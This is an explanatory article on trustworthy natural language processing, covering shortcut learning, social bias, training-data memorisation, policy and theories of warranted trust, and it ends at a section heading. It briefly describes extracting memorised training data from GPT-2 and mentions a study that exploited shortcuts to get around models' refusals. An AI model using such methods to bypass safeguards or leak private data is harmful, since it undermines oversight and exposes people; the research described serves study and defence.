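# Trustworthy natural language processing: its aims, its workshops and the problem of explanation quality

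## How trustworthiness became a concern in language technology

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to work with human language, such as programs that sort email, translate documents, answer questions or hold a conversation. Trustworthy NLP is the study of whether these systems deserve people's reliance on them. For decades, researchers judged the systems mainly by accuracy, the share of answers they got right. From about 2016, researchers gathered evidence that an accurate system can still fail the people who depend on it. For example, it may score well only because of a quirk in the test data, or it may output a stranger's phone number. "Trustworthy" became the usual term for the qualities that accuracy doesn't measure.

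### What a language system takes in and returns

The simplest kind of system is a classifier. It takes in a piece of text and returns a label from a fixed list, with a number for how strongly it favours that label. A sentiment classifier, for example, sorts reviews into positive and negative. Give it this one:

> The plot is thin, but the acting is superb

Suppose the classifier returns 0.90 for "positive". With two labels the numbers add up to 1, so "negative" gets 0.10, and the classifier's answer is "positive". Researchers write the number as *f(x)*, where *x* is the text, and call it a probability. But the 0.90 is the result of a calculation, and they need to check separately whether nine in ten reviews with that score are positive.

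Developers derive that calculation from reviews that people have already labelled, rather than writing its rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the labels. Developers keep some labelled reviews out of training so that they can test the finished classifier on new text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, split 2,000 book reviews this way, using 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. A classifier that labels 360 of the 400 correctly has a test accuracy of 90%. That figure is a good guide to later performance only if later reviews resemble the test reviews. Since the training and test sets usually come from the same collection, a quirk of the collection will be in both, and the test will not expose it.

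How much of the calculation a person can follow depends on the type of classifier. Logistic regression, an older method, gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With invented weights of +2.9 for "superb", −1.1 for "thin", +0.4 for "but" and zero for everything else, the sum is 2.2 and the probability is 0.90. A reader can see that the probability is high because "superb" outweighs "thin". Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, group logistic regression with decision trees and rules as "white box" techniques. They describe the field's move from these to neural networks, which in many cases performed much better but were much harder to interpret.

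A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, often several hundred long, and passes the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. These layers mix the numbers for one word with those for its neighbours. By the last layer, the effect of "superb" depends on "but", on "thin" and on the rest of the sentence, and usually no single parameter stands for any of them. A developer can print out every parameter and still not know why the network returned 0.90.

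Other systems return text. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) set out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, it does this one token at a time, so that the probability of a whole passage is a product:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training on a huge body of text raises the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. To generate text, the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained this way at very large scale. Given the film review and a plain-English question about it, an LLM can also classify the review's sentiment.

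### Three forms of explanation

Because the network's output comes without reasons, researchers have had to devise ways to find them. Three forms of explanation matter most, and each can apply to the film review.

- Highlighted words. A feature attribution method gives each input word a score for how much it contributed to the output, and a display shades the words accordingly. Here "superb" might be dark green and "thin" a pale red.
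- Written explanations. The system returns a sentence such as "The reviewer finds the plot weak, but the praise for the acting counts for more." When a language model writes this about its own output, it is a self-explanation.
- Accounts of internal components. Researchers look inside the network for a part that performs some step, such as discounting whatever comes before "but". Then they switch that part off and watch whether the 0.90 moves. This line of work is mechanistic interpretability.

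In any of these forms an explanation can convince a reader and still misdescribe the calculation.

Highlighting words was the first popular way to explain a model's output. It was the most common display in the 50 explanation papers that Danilevsky and colleagues surveyed, 46 of which dealt with single predictions rather than with a model's behaviour as a whole. Written explanations became more common with LLMs. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) used an LLM to select about 2,000 papers on interpreting language models from over 14,000, then sorted them by type. The number of papers had doubled since LLMs appeared, and nearly half of those from outside NLP now featured written explanations. Explanations of a model's internal components rarely appeared outside the field, which makes sense because a developer may want to repair a component, while a physician wants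 to know about a particular patient.

### A field that ranked systems by accuracy

In 1979 the computational linguist David G. Hays wrote that trust comes from knowing where a thing came from and what it can do, a definition that *Establishing Trustworthiness* (2023) revived. In their everyday work, however, researchers took a narrower approach. They turned a language task into a dataset, built a system for it and used a metric to compare the system's answers with human ones.

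Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, trace the practice of ranking systems on a shared task from the Message Understanding Conferences, citing a 1995 account, to benchmarks such as GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks with a public leaderboard. They grant that leaderboards drove real progress in accuracy, but they use economic terms to criticize what the rankings leave out. A leaderboard rewards an improvement only when it changes a model's rank, whereas someone who has to run the model benefits from any gain in accuracy and is worse off if the model is larger, slower or uses more energy.

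Suppose a simple word-counting system scores 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and the current leader 92%. A light, cheap model that scores 85% would suit many users, but few people build one because it would earn them no credit on the leaderboard. Leaderboards also failed to reward fairness and robustness (holding up when inputs change), and some models reached the top while carrying racial and gender biases. There were exceptions, such as one leaderboard that ranked models by how unbiased they were and another that listed model size but did not count it in the ranking. At this stage the complaints came mostly from practitioners, who got models that were expensive or brittle in ways the rankings did not show.

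### Right for the wrong reasons

Researchers also found that a high accuracy figure could be misleading. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described a classifier they had trained to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christianity newsgroup. It got 94% of held-out posts right, but it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same newsgroups, so relying on these words worked for them too.

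The three authors collected 819 web pages on each subject to test how well the classifier worked on other material. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Newsgroup test set | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Misleading words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing gives 50%. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier.

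"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) separates two questions a user may have about a classifier, whether to act on a particular prediction and whether to use the model at all. To help answer both, it introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for producing explanations that works on any classifier because it needs only inputs and outputs.

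For the film review it would go like this. LIME makes thousands of damaged copies of the sentence by deleting words at random, and runs each copy through the classifier to get its probability. It then fits a simple weighted sum, *g*, to those results, giving more importance to copies that are close to the original. If copies without "superb" get much lower probabilities than copies with it, "superb" ends up with a large positive weight. Formally, LIME looks for the *g* that makes this total small:

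$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here *z* is a damaged copy, *z′* records which words are left in it, *f(z)* is the classifier's probability and *π* measures how close the copy is to the original review *x*. Capping the number of words with non-zero weights, at ten in many of the experiments, keeps the result short enough to read. The output is a list of weighted words, much like the readable logistic regression above, but it holds only for text close to one sentence.

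That last condition is also the method's weak point. *g* only approximates the classifier, and no weighted sum will do that well if the classifier behaves in a complicated way even close to the review. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this, but when they tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that the important words were known, it recovered more than 90% of those words.

They also tested explanations on people. Workers from an online marketplace, with no machine-learning expertise, could generally pick the better of the two newsgroup classifiers once they saw which words each one relied on. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted it after seeing ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. After seeing explanations,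 3 did. The study was small and the fault was planted, but it illustrated that a few correct answers can win trust even from people who have studied machine learning.

Two studies of natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding, strongly suggested that the problem was not limited to the newsgroup data. In this task a system receives a premise and a hypothesis, each one sentence, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, the best-known dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Because the right answer depends on the premise, the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common answer,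 which is right about 34% of the time, but it got 67% right.

The workers' habits had made the labels predictable from the hypotheses alone. To contradict a premise, many of them used "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write a hypothesis that followed from the premise, they made the premise vaguer, so that dogs in a field became animals outdoors. Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into examples that their classifier got right without seeing the premise and examples that it got wrong. The strongest of three leading models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. So the models had some real ability, but less than the overall score of 86.5% suggested.

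*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models assume that a hypothesis follows from a premise whenever the premise contains all its words. This shortcut often gives the right answer, but it fails for a pair like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The paper used 30,000 generated sentence pairs. The shortcut, or a narrower version of it, gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models that had done well on the usual test were nearly always correct on the first half. On the second half, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, then a leading model, got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

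The training data explain much of this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so a model could rely on the shortcut and still get most of these examples right. Adding more contradicting examples to the training set made the failures less severe. The finding was still troubling for anyone deploying a system, because a test score described performance on text like the test text but did not show how similar the text had to be.

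The problem has persisted in other forms, although today's models are far more capable than the older ones behind these results. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same sort of giveaway in inference datasets that LLMs had written in place of crowd workers. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) showed LLMs relying on accidental links between sentence structure and subject area, and used that reliance to get around models' refusals. The study left out reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. In 2026 researchers were still developing remedies. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to rewrite the input so that the suspected shortcut changes, then averages the first model's predictions over the rewrites.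 *UNMASK* (2026) uses an LLM to propose suspicious surface patterns in a text classifier's training data, each written as a small program that can check any input for the pattern.

### People who never chose the system

Shortcuts harm people who rely on a system's answers. Research on social bias extended the concern to the people whom the text describes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many systems. Subtracting one word's numbers from another's partly captures how the words are related, so the difference between "man" and "woman" resembles the difference between "king" and "queen". In embeddings trained on Google News articles, it also resembled the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

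"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" gives a hypothetical example of how gender bias in word embeddings could hurt someone. Suppose a search engine uses embeddings to rank the home pages of computer science students, and two pages are identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary. Because the embeddings place computing terms closer to male names, John's page ranks higher. Embeddings were already widely used when the paper appeared, and someone in Mary's position would have had no way of knowing that they had lowered her ranking.

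Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, measured bias in finished systems. They wrote 8,640 short sentences from templates, including many pairs that differ only in the person, such as "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry". Then they had 219 entries to a public competition score the sentences for emotion on a scale from 0 to 1. The same test on the film review would replace "the acting" with "the actor" and then "the actress", and check whether the score stayed at 0.90.

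For most of the systems, the scores shifted consistently with gender or race. The shifts were small, about 0.02 on average in the anger task, and varied in direction. Of the 46 systems in that task, 21 gave higher anger scores to the sentences about women, 13 gave higher scores to those about men, and 12 showed no significant difference. Whether 0.02 matters depends on what someone does with the score, and the study does not settle that. Blodgett, Barocas and Daumé (2020) found similar gaps across the field. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, they read 146 papers on bias in NLP and judged their motivations often vague. They asked researchers to spell out which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why.

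Language models also raised concerns about the people whose words were in their training data. Before 2020, many researchers assumed that a large language model would not reproduce individual documents, because it went through a vast collection of text only a few times and did about as well on new text as on its training text. Carlini and colleagues tested this assumption on GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. They generated large amounts of text and looked for passages to which GPT-2 gave an unusually high probability compared with another measure, such as the probability given by a second language model. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, over 600 were word-for-word copies from the training data. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

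Those details were already on the public web, as contact information for a software project. Carlini and colleagues object to the change of setting, since a chat program might give the same number to someone who asked about something else. They also found that a string could leak after appearing in a single training document, and that larger models leaked more than smaller ones, at a time when the field was building larger models. Models other than GPT-2 also memorise training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extracting memorised text from ChatGPT, and *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined the memorisation of email addresses in newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

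### Governments adopt the word

By 2019 public bodies were using "trustworthy" as a policy term for AI in general, not only for language systems. On 8 April that year an expert group convened by the European Commission published the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which set out seven requirements. Six weeks later the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It has since revised the Recommendation twice, partly to take account of systems that generate content. The Recommendation commits its adherents to promoting "trustworthy AI", and one of its principles calls for explanation so that a person harmed by an AI system's output has enough information to challenge it.

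Neither document had the force of law, but the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) bound US federal agencies outside defence and intelligence. It required the workings and results of their AI to be "sufficiently understandable" to experts, users and others as appropriate, and it told agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI. Developers had first used explanations to catch bad classifiers, but now officials might have to give them to citizens.

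NLP researchers had worked on fairness, privacy and explanation largely in separate groups. On 10 June 2021 the first workshop on trustworthy NLP, *TrustNLP* (2021), brought the three topics together in one programme.

### From research systems to a billion users

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, most people who directly used a state-of-the-art language model were researchers or developers. Five days after the release, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had a million users. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists the company's later figures in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026): 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026.

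The old way of testing did not fit chat models, as *Establishing Trustworthiness* describes. When a system had one task, a test set for that task was informative, within the limits that the shortcut studies had exposed. Users can ask a chat model for anything, and most of their requests have no test set. Outsiders also usually do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot rule out that a model was trained on the test questions. Users are less able than developers to notice a wrong answer, and they often ask because they do not know the answer themselves.

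According to *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026), a report by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% two years earlier, though the question's wording changed in between. Searching for information was the most common purpose. Among employed adults, 40% of men and 35% of women used chatbots for work tasks. About one in five adults had sought medical advice from a chatbot, and 8% of men and 11% of women had used one for emotional support.

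*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that some people who ask chatbots medical questions want help diagnosing themselves, while others want to understand a laboratory result. Nearly all of them find the information helpful, though that doesn't mean it is correct. Politics is a smaller use so far. In October 2026, 8% of adults told Pew they were consulting chatbots about that year's elections, and *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) adds that 40% of this group wanted suggestions on how to vote.

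The newest products also act on a user's behalf. OpenAI introduced agents called "dots" in September 2026 and by December included them in its $20-a-month plan. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes them as running without waiting for a prompt, watching a user's email and calendar for changes, and browsing websites on a remote computer. With permission, a dot can log in to the user's accounts and, in the United States, pay for things if the user confirms each payment. A mistake can therefore cost the user money, which is more serious than the sentiment classifier mislabelling a film review.

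In the February survey, 51% of US adults said they never use a chatbot, and Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) gives their reasons. Lack of interest was the most common reason, at 83%, but 79% cited worry about what would happen to their personal information, and 76% did not trust chatbots to give accurate answers.

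## What it means to trust a language system

About three-quarters of the Americans who never use chatbots told Pew that they don't trust the answers to be accurate. On its own, that figure doesn't show whether they are right. Trust is the belief that a system will behave as expected when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to behave that way. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) tried to specify how the two should be connected. Later researchers, including some who disagree with them, have adopted their terms.

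### Risk and a stated contract

Jacovi and colleagues start from a sociological definition of trust between people. One person trusts another when she believes that he will act in her interest and accepts that his actions could hurt her. Trusting him lets her predict his behavior well enough to cooperate with him. Jacovi and colleagues make risk a condition of trust in AI too, so the user must regard some outcome as bad and think it possible but not certain. A loan officer who relies on a credit-scoring system meets this condition, because a wrong score may lead to a loan that the borrower never repays. Someone who runs a film review through a sentiment classifier out of curiosity does not meet it, so she isn't trusting the classifier even if she believes its answer.

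This condition rules out much research. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations in NLP. For each dataset, Jacovi and colleagues asked whether a wrong answer would harm anyone and whether the task takes enough effort that a person would depend on help. They used length as a rough measure of effort and set the threshold at about 774 tokens, which take a few minutes to read. The examples in one dataset average 16 tokens, which a person can check at a glance.

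Only two or three of the seven datasets passed on both counts. One is Evidence Inference, in which the user reads an article on a clinical trial, 4,761 tokens long on average, and works out whether a treatment raised a certain outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. The lines are approximate, and Jacovi and colleagues accept that even an easy task can call for trust if the stakes are high. But a study that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task with nothing at stake measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

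A user also has to trust a system to do something in particular. Jacovi and colleagues, borrowing from philosophical work on trust between people, call this expected behaviour a contract and argue that all trust in AI is trust in some contract. A contract may be written down or merely understood, and it can concern accuracy, privacy, equal treatment or anything else a user might count on. Each of the European Commission's seven requirements could supply one. Someone may trust a translation program to convey the gist of a letter without trusting it to keep the letter private. Trust also depends on context, since a medical classifier may do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state their contracts, because otherwise users will assume contracts that the developers never meant to keep.

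Jacovi and colleagues conclude, from a case similar to the one below, that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user can tell the answers it gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose a two-label classifier is right half the time, no better than chance, and an explanation shows that it gets 90% of short reviews right and 10% of long ones, with equal numbers of each (these figures are invented). Its accuracy is still 50%, but a user now has good reason to rely on it for short reviews.

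### Trust with the right cause

A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. This doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the system, so people can trust a system that is not trustworthy and distrust one that is. Jacovi and colleagues call a person's trust in a model to keep a contract *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness caused that trust. The test is whether one could, at least in theory, change the person's trust by changing the model's ability to keep the contract.

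Their example is a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a user who trusts a model because of its interface will often be trusting a good model. But her trust is unwarranted, even if nothing ever goes wrong, because it would stay the same if the model got worse and the interface didn't change.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) sets out the possibilities in a table. Miller also co-wrote the 2021 account with three others.

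| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| **Distrusted** | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

The table is slightly misleading on its own, because it would put the user with the polished screen and the good model in the top left box even though her trust has the wrong cause. Miller keeps the causal condition in his text, but not everyone does. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) read 65 papers for *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* and found "warranted trust" defined in one place by its cause and in another as a match between what a system can do and what users think it can do. They suggest calling the match "appropriate trust" and keeping "warranted" for the causal idea.

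The distinction matters in practice for chatbots because developers update them often. Users whose trust matches a model's ability by luck won't adjust that trust when the next version turns out worse.

### Reasoning and track record

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways for a trustworthy system to earn warranted trust. A user gains *intrinsic trust* if she understands how the system really reached its output and that process fits her own idea of good reasoning. They compare this to trusting a doctor who cites studies. The patient doesn't have to understand the studies, as long as he can see that they are respectable and support the doctor's claims. In the case of the film review, most readers would be satisfied to learn that the classifier had given the most weight to "superb", but not that it had counted the commas.

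However sensible an explanation looks, it can produce intrinsic trust only if it describes the calculation accurately and the user has some idea what good reasoning on the subject looks like. A layperson may be able to follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist task without being able to tell whether the tree is a good one. Many people who ask a chatbot about a laboratory result are probably in this position.

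*Extrinsic trust* comes from a system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, the system's record in actual use or its results on a test set. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation, and it is warranted only if a system that couldn't keep the contract would fail that evaluation. The test cases must therefore resemble the cases the system will later handle, conditions must not change much after the test, and the score must measure what the contract specifies. The newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers passed an evaluation whose test cases didn't resemble later ones. One advantage of test sets over records of live use is that researchers can design them to check a single contract, such as equal accuracy for people of different races.

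Papers on explainable AI often say they aim to increase users' trust. Jacovi and colleagues replace this with three aims, each tied to a stated contract. An explanation can make a system more trustworthy, as with the short and long reviews, where it gave users a way to sort good answers from bad. It can also lead people to trust a system that deserves it, or to distrust one that doesn't. Explanations had this last effect with the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Most of the students who had trusted it stopped, which would count as a failure if the aim were to increase trust.

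### Measuring how much trust is warranted

The causal definition suggests an experiment, which Jacovi and colleagues outline. Researchers measure users' trust, change the model's real trustworthiness (for instance by handicapping it), and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, staff at an advice office use a language model to judge whether a client's letter needs a reply within a week. They can accept the model's answer or read the letter themselves. Reading takes time, but a missed deadline costs the client money. The researchers measure trust as the share of answers that staff accept without reading the letter. The model starts out 95% accurate. The researchers then secretly degrade it to 70%, give staff a few weeks to encounter its mistakes, and measure trust again. They do this with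 three groups, each shown something different on screen.

| What staff see | Accepted unread at 95% accuracy | Accepted unread at 70% accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| The answer and a fluent written explanation | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| The answer and the sentence in the letter that it rests on | 75% | 40% | 35 points |

The fluent explanation produced the most trust in the first measurement, but the second showed that almost none of that trust depended on how good the model was. The highlighted sentence produced the least trust initially but the most warranted trust. Researchers who took only the first measurement would therefore recommend the fluent explanation.

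Reliance may change for reasons other than the model's degradation, so the researchers would also want a comparison group of staff whose model stays at 95% accuracy. If acceptance fell by 3 points in that group, about 3 points of each fall in the table would have nothing to do with the degradation. The definition covers any change in the model that would alter people's trust, but the experiment tried only one. The 70% who kept accepting bare answers might still have stopped trusting a model that was right 40% of the time.

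Miller turns the idea into requirements for any study of whether explanations affect trust. Participants need a task with a measurable outcome, a risk they know about, and a system whose trustworthiness the researchers vary. To measure the trust people demonstrate, and not only what they report on a questionnaire, the study must also give them a real choice about whether to rely on the system. In one design he recommends, participants get to know two systems without being told which is better, then choose one to handle each new task before seeing either system's answer. If an explanation method works, people who saw its explanations should choose the better system more often.

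What people report can differ from what they do, and *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) suggests that confusing the two may be one reason studies disagree about whether transparency increases trust. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had already found such a mismatch in an experiment similar to the one above. They recruited 327 people to play a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. Each participant labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled them again after seeing a classifier's verdicts. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate, and the researchers had trained the 3% version on reversed labels. Participants saw either the four words that most influenced the classifier's verdict highlighted, four random words highlighted, or no highlights. The researchers gave them a questionnaire and also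 counted how often they changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one.

Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and accurate highlights did not lead people to trust the bad classifier. With the 76% classifier, random highlights reduced trust and accurate ones did not. With the 97% classifier, both kinds reduced it. On the whole this is encouraging, because people's trust followed the quality of the system. But the participants could judge a tweet for themselves in seconds, and they were playing a role, so mistakes had little consequence for them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together can't check the answer so easily and could be harmed if it is wrong.

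Many other studies do give participants something to lose. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues found some element of risk in 78% of the user studies they reviewed, usually points to win or lose, or a bonus that depended on performance. Only one used an inherently dangerous task, taking apart vehicle batteries. Studies that measured trust as a belief most often varied the system's reliability and then asked people how much they trusted it. One study lowered the reliability from 100% to 67%, 50% and finally zero.

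### Knowing where a system came from

In *Applications*, a one-page introduction to six conference papers in 1979, David Hays reported asking his students how far they would trust a computer. They trusted their pocket calculators to add up, but would not accept a computer as a friend. He thought that nobody yet had experience of computers worthy of trust "in any but simple matters". He wrote that trust "arises from knowledge of origin as well as from knowledge of functional capacity."

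Hays used "origin" to mean a shared genetic and cultural history. He wrote that this history confirms that a neighbour can be trusted more strongly than even broad experience of the neighbour does, and that in a crisis people fall back on trusting those who look and smell like them. He was describing what makes people trust, whether or not it should. On the causal definition, trust based on looks alone is unwarranted.

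*Establishing Trustworthiness* turns his sentence into a working definition of trustworthiness for language models, in which origin means where a model's data and abilities come from. In it, Litschko and colleagues divide the knowledge people need into four parts: what goes into a model, how it behaves, what its evaluation covers and where its training data came from. They argue that the field used to know more about each. Researchers once chose by hand which features of a text a system would use. They also built systems as a series of separate steps, so they could inspect the result of each step before it went into the next. A large network trained to do the whole task at once has no such separate steps to inspect.

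Much of what Litschko and colleagues recommend fits the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic trust. They want researchers to check a model's reasoning by comparing the skills a question requires with the skills the model used to answer it. They also suggest that developers publish a track record of a model's inputs and outputs, so that people can look up how it did on requests like their own.

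Origin is harder to classify. If a model's training data contained very little legal text, a lawyer has a reason for caution before anyone tests the model or examines its inner workings. Jacovi and colleagues deliberately exclude trust based on who built a model. They treat it as trust between people, which their definition of warranted trust doesn't cover. This keeps the theory simple, but an ordinary user may know little about a chatbot except who made it. According to Litschko and colleagues, commercial models also fall short on both of Hays's counts, because their data are secret and their behaviour changes over time. A good record from last spring may therefore not apply to the current model.

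### Whether anyone needs to look inside

Max Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, argues in *Trust in AI* (2022) that the emphasis on understanding a model's reasoning is a mistake. He points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that patients learn to trust their pacemakers. He argues that interpretability, meaning insight into how a model makes its decisions, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, but that being able to run the model at will, as a black box, is both necessary and sufficient.

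Shen accepts that trust is always trust in a contract, but he defines a contract more strictly. It consists of a population of inputs, *P*, a set of measurements to make on the model's behaviour, *T*, and a rule, *S*, that returns 1 if the model *f* passes and 0 if it fails. Trustworthiness then becomes a probability, given the available evidence *B*:

$$\Pr\bigl(S(f,T,P)=1 \mid B\bigr)$$

If a contract concerns only what outputs the model gives for its inputs, anyone who can run the model on any input can collect the evidence needed to judge whether the model meets it. Black-box access is then sufficient, and interpretability is unnecessary.

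Shen argues that interpretability is not sufficient by comparing models with software and medicines. Programmers can trust a very short program after reading it, but they test a long one, and regulators want trials of a drug no matter how good the theory behind it is. His claim that black-box access is necessary is weaker than his title suggests, because he makes it for "many real problems" and allows that inspection alone can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple.

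The argument refutes the common claim that nobody can trust a model without understanding it. It is a weaker objection to Jacovi and colleagues, who never made that claim, since extrinsic trust doesn't require understanding a model's internals. Defenders of intrinsic trust can still dispute how much it matters in practice that testing is sufficient, and Shen's concessions support most of their case. He grants that testing can take enormous effort. He also grants that understanding a model can reduce the data required, can help when nobody has stated the contract precisely, and is especially good at exposing faults.

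Testing a model thoroughly can take a lot of effort. Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is less than about 3/*n*. So a model that passes 3,000 tests could plausibly still fail nearly 1 time in 1,000. At that rate, if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked one question, there would be more than a million failures. The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of what people will ask, which is very hard to ensure when they can ask anything. And running the model isn't much help to users who can't judge its answers, such as a patient who can ask a chatbot as many questions as she likes and still not know which replies are correct.

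A person who learns that the newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting" has reason to distrust it without collecting new web pages to test it on. Shen gives the similar example of an image classifier that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Intrinsic trust is a stronger source of warranted distrust than of confidence, because one bad reason is enough to expect failures, while even dozens of good reasons don't establish that a model will succeed.

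An explanation may also be wrong, so the user has to decide whether to trust it as well as the model. Shen cites experiments in which people relied too much on models they could see into and were worse at correcting those models' mistakes. Testing and explaining also overlap more than his argument allows. LIME, the explanation method that exposed "Posting", needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs, which is the access Shen recommends. A careful developer would want both kinds of evidence, and would rely more on testing the easier the contract was to state and sample.

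### How researchers use the words

Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, searched the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), one of the main venues for research on the ethics of AI. They found 57 papers that mentioned trust in AI, 24.3% of the total. For each one, they tried to record who trusted what, on what basis, to what end and why it mattered. They usually had to infer the answers because the papers didn't include them.

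The five questions have three possible answers each, which gives 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Promoting "trust in AI" may be the stated aim of both a paper about helping a doctor decide when to follow a diagnostic tool and a paper about the public's faith in regulators. Knowles and colleagues doubt that comparing the findings of such different papers makes much sense.

They also separate people who use a system from people who are subject to it. The account of Jacovi and colleagues fits the second group poorly, because it holds that trust involves accepting a risk. The student whose home page a search engine ranks lower because her name is Mary has accepted no risk, and probably doesn't know the system exists. Knowles and colleagues question whether it makes sense to speak of such a person's trust in the technology at all. It may be more useful to ask whether she can trust the organisation that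 runs it, or the laws that restrain it.

"Trustworthiness" also has no settled meaning. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) screened 235 papers from two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, and analysed the 43 that discussed the idea in some depth. It found seven conceptions of trustworthiness, including transparency, passing audits, technical reliability and how human a system seems to its users. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers and reliability in only 3, which is odd because in ordinary speech "trustworthy" means little more than "reliable".

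The papers also mixed up trust and trustworthiness, which Jacovi and colleagues had separated. Some measured trustworthiness by asking people how they felt about a system or by watching whether they followed its advice, but both methods measure trust. Others used technical scores such as precision. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues found little theory relating the two kinds of measurement.

Of the 43 papers reviewed, 34 made no explicit attempt to check that a system had the qualities in question, either by examining it or by observing it in real use. That count is a little unfair because about a third of the papers discuss what trustworthiness should be and have no system to check. But even if all of those are among the 34, roughly 20 of the remaining 29 made no such attempt.

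## The properties a trustworthy system is tested for

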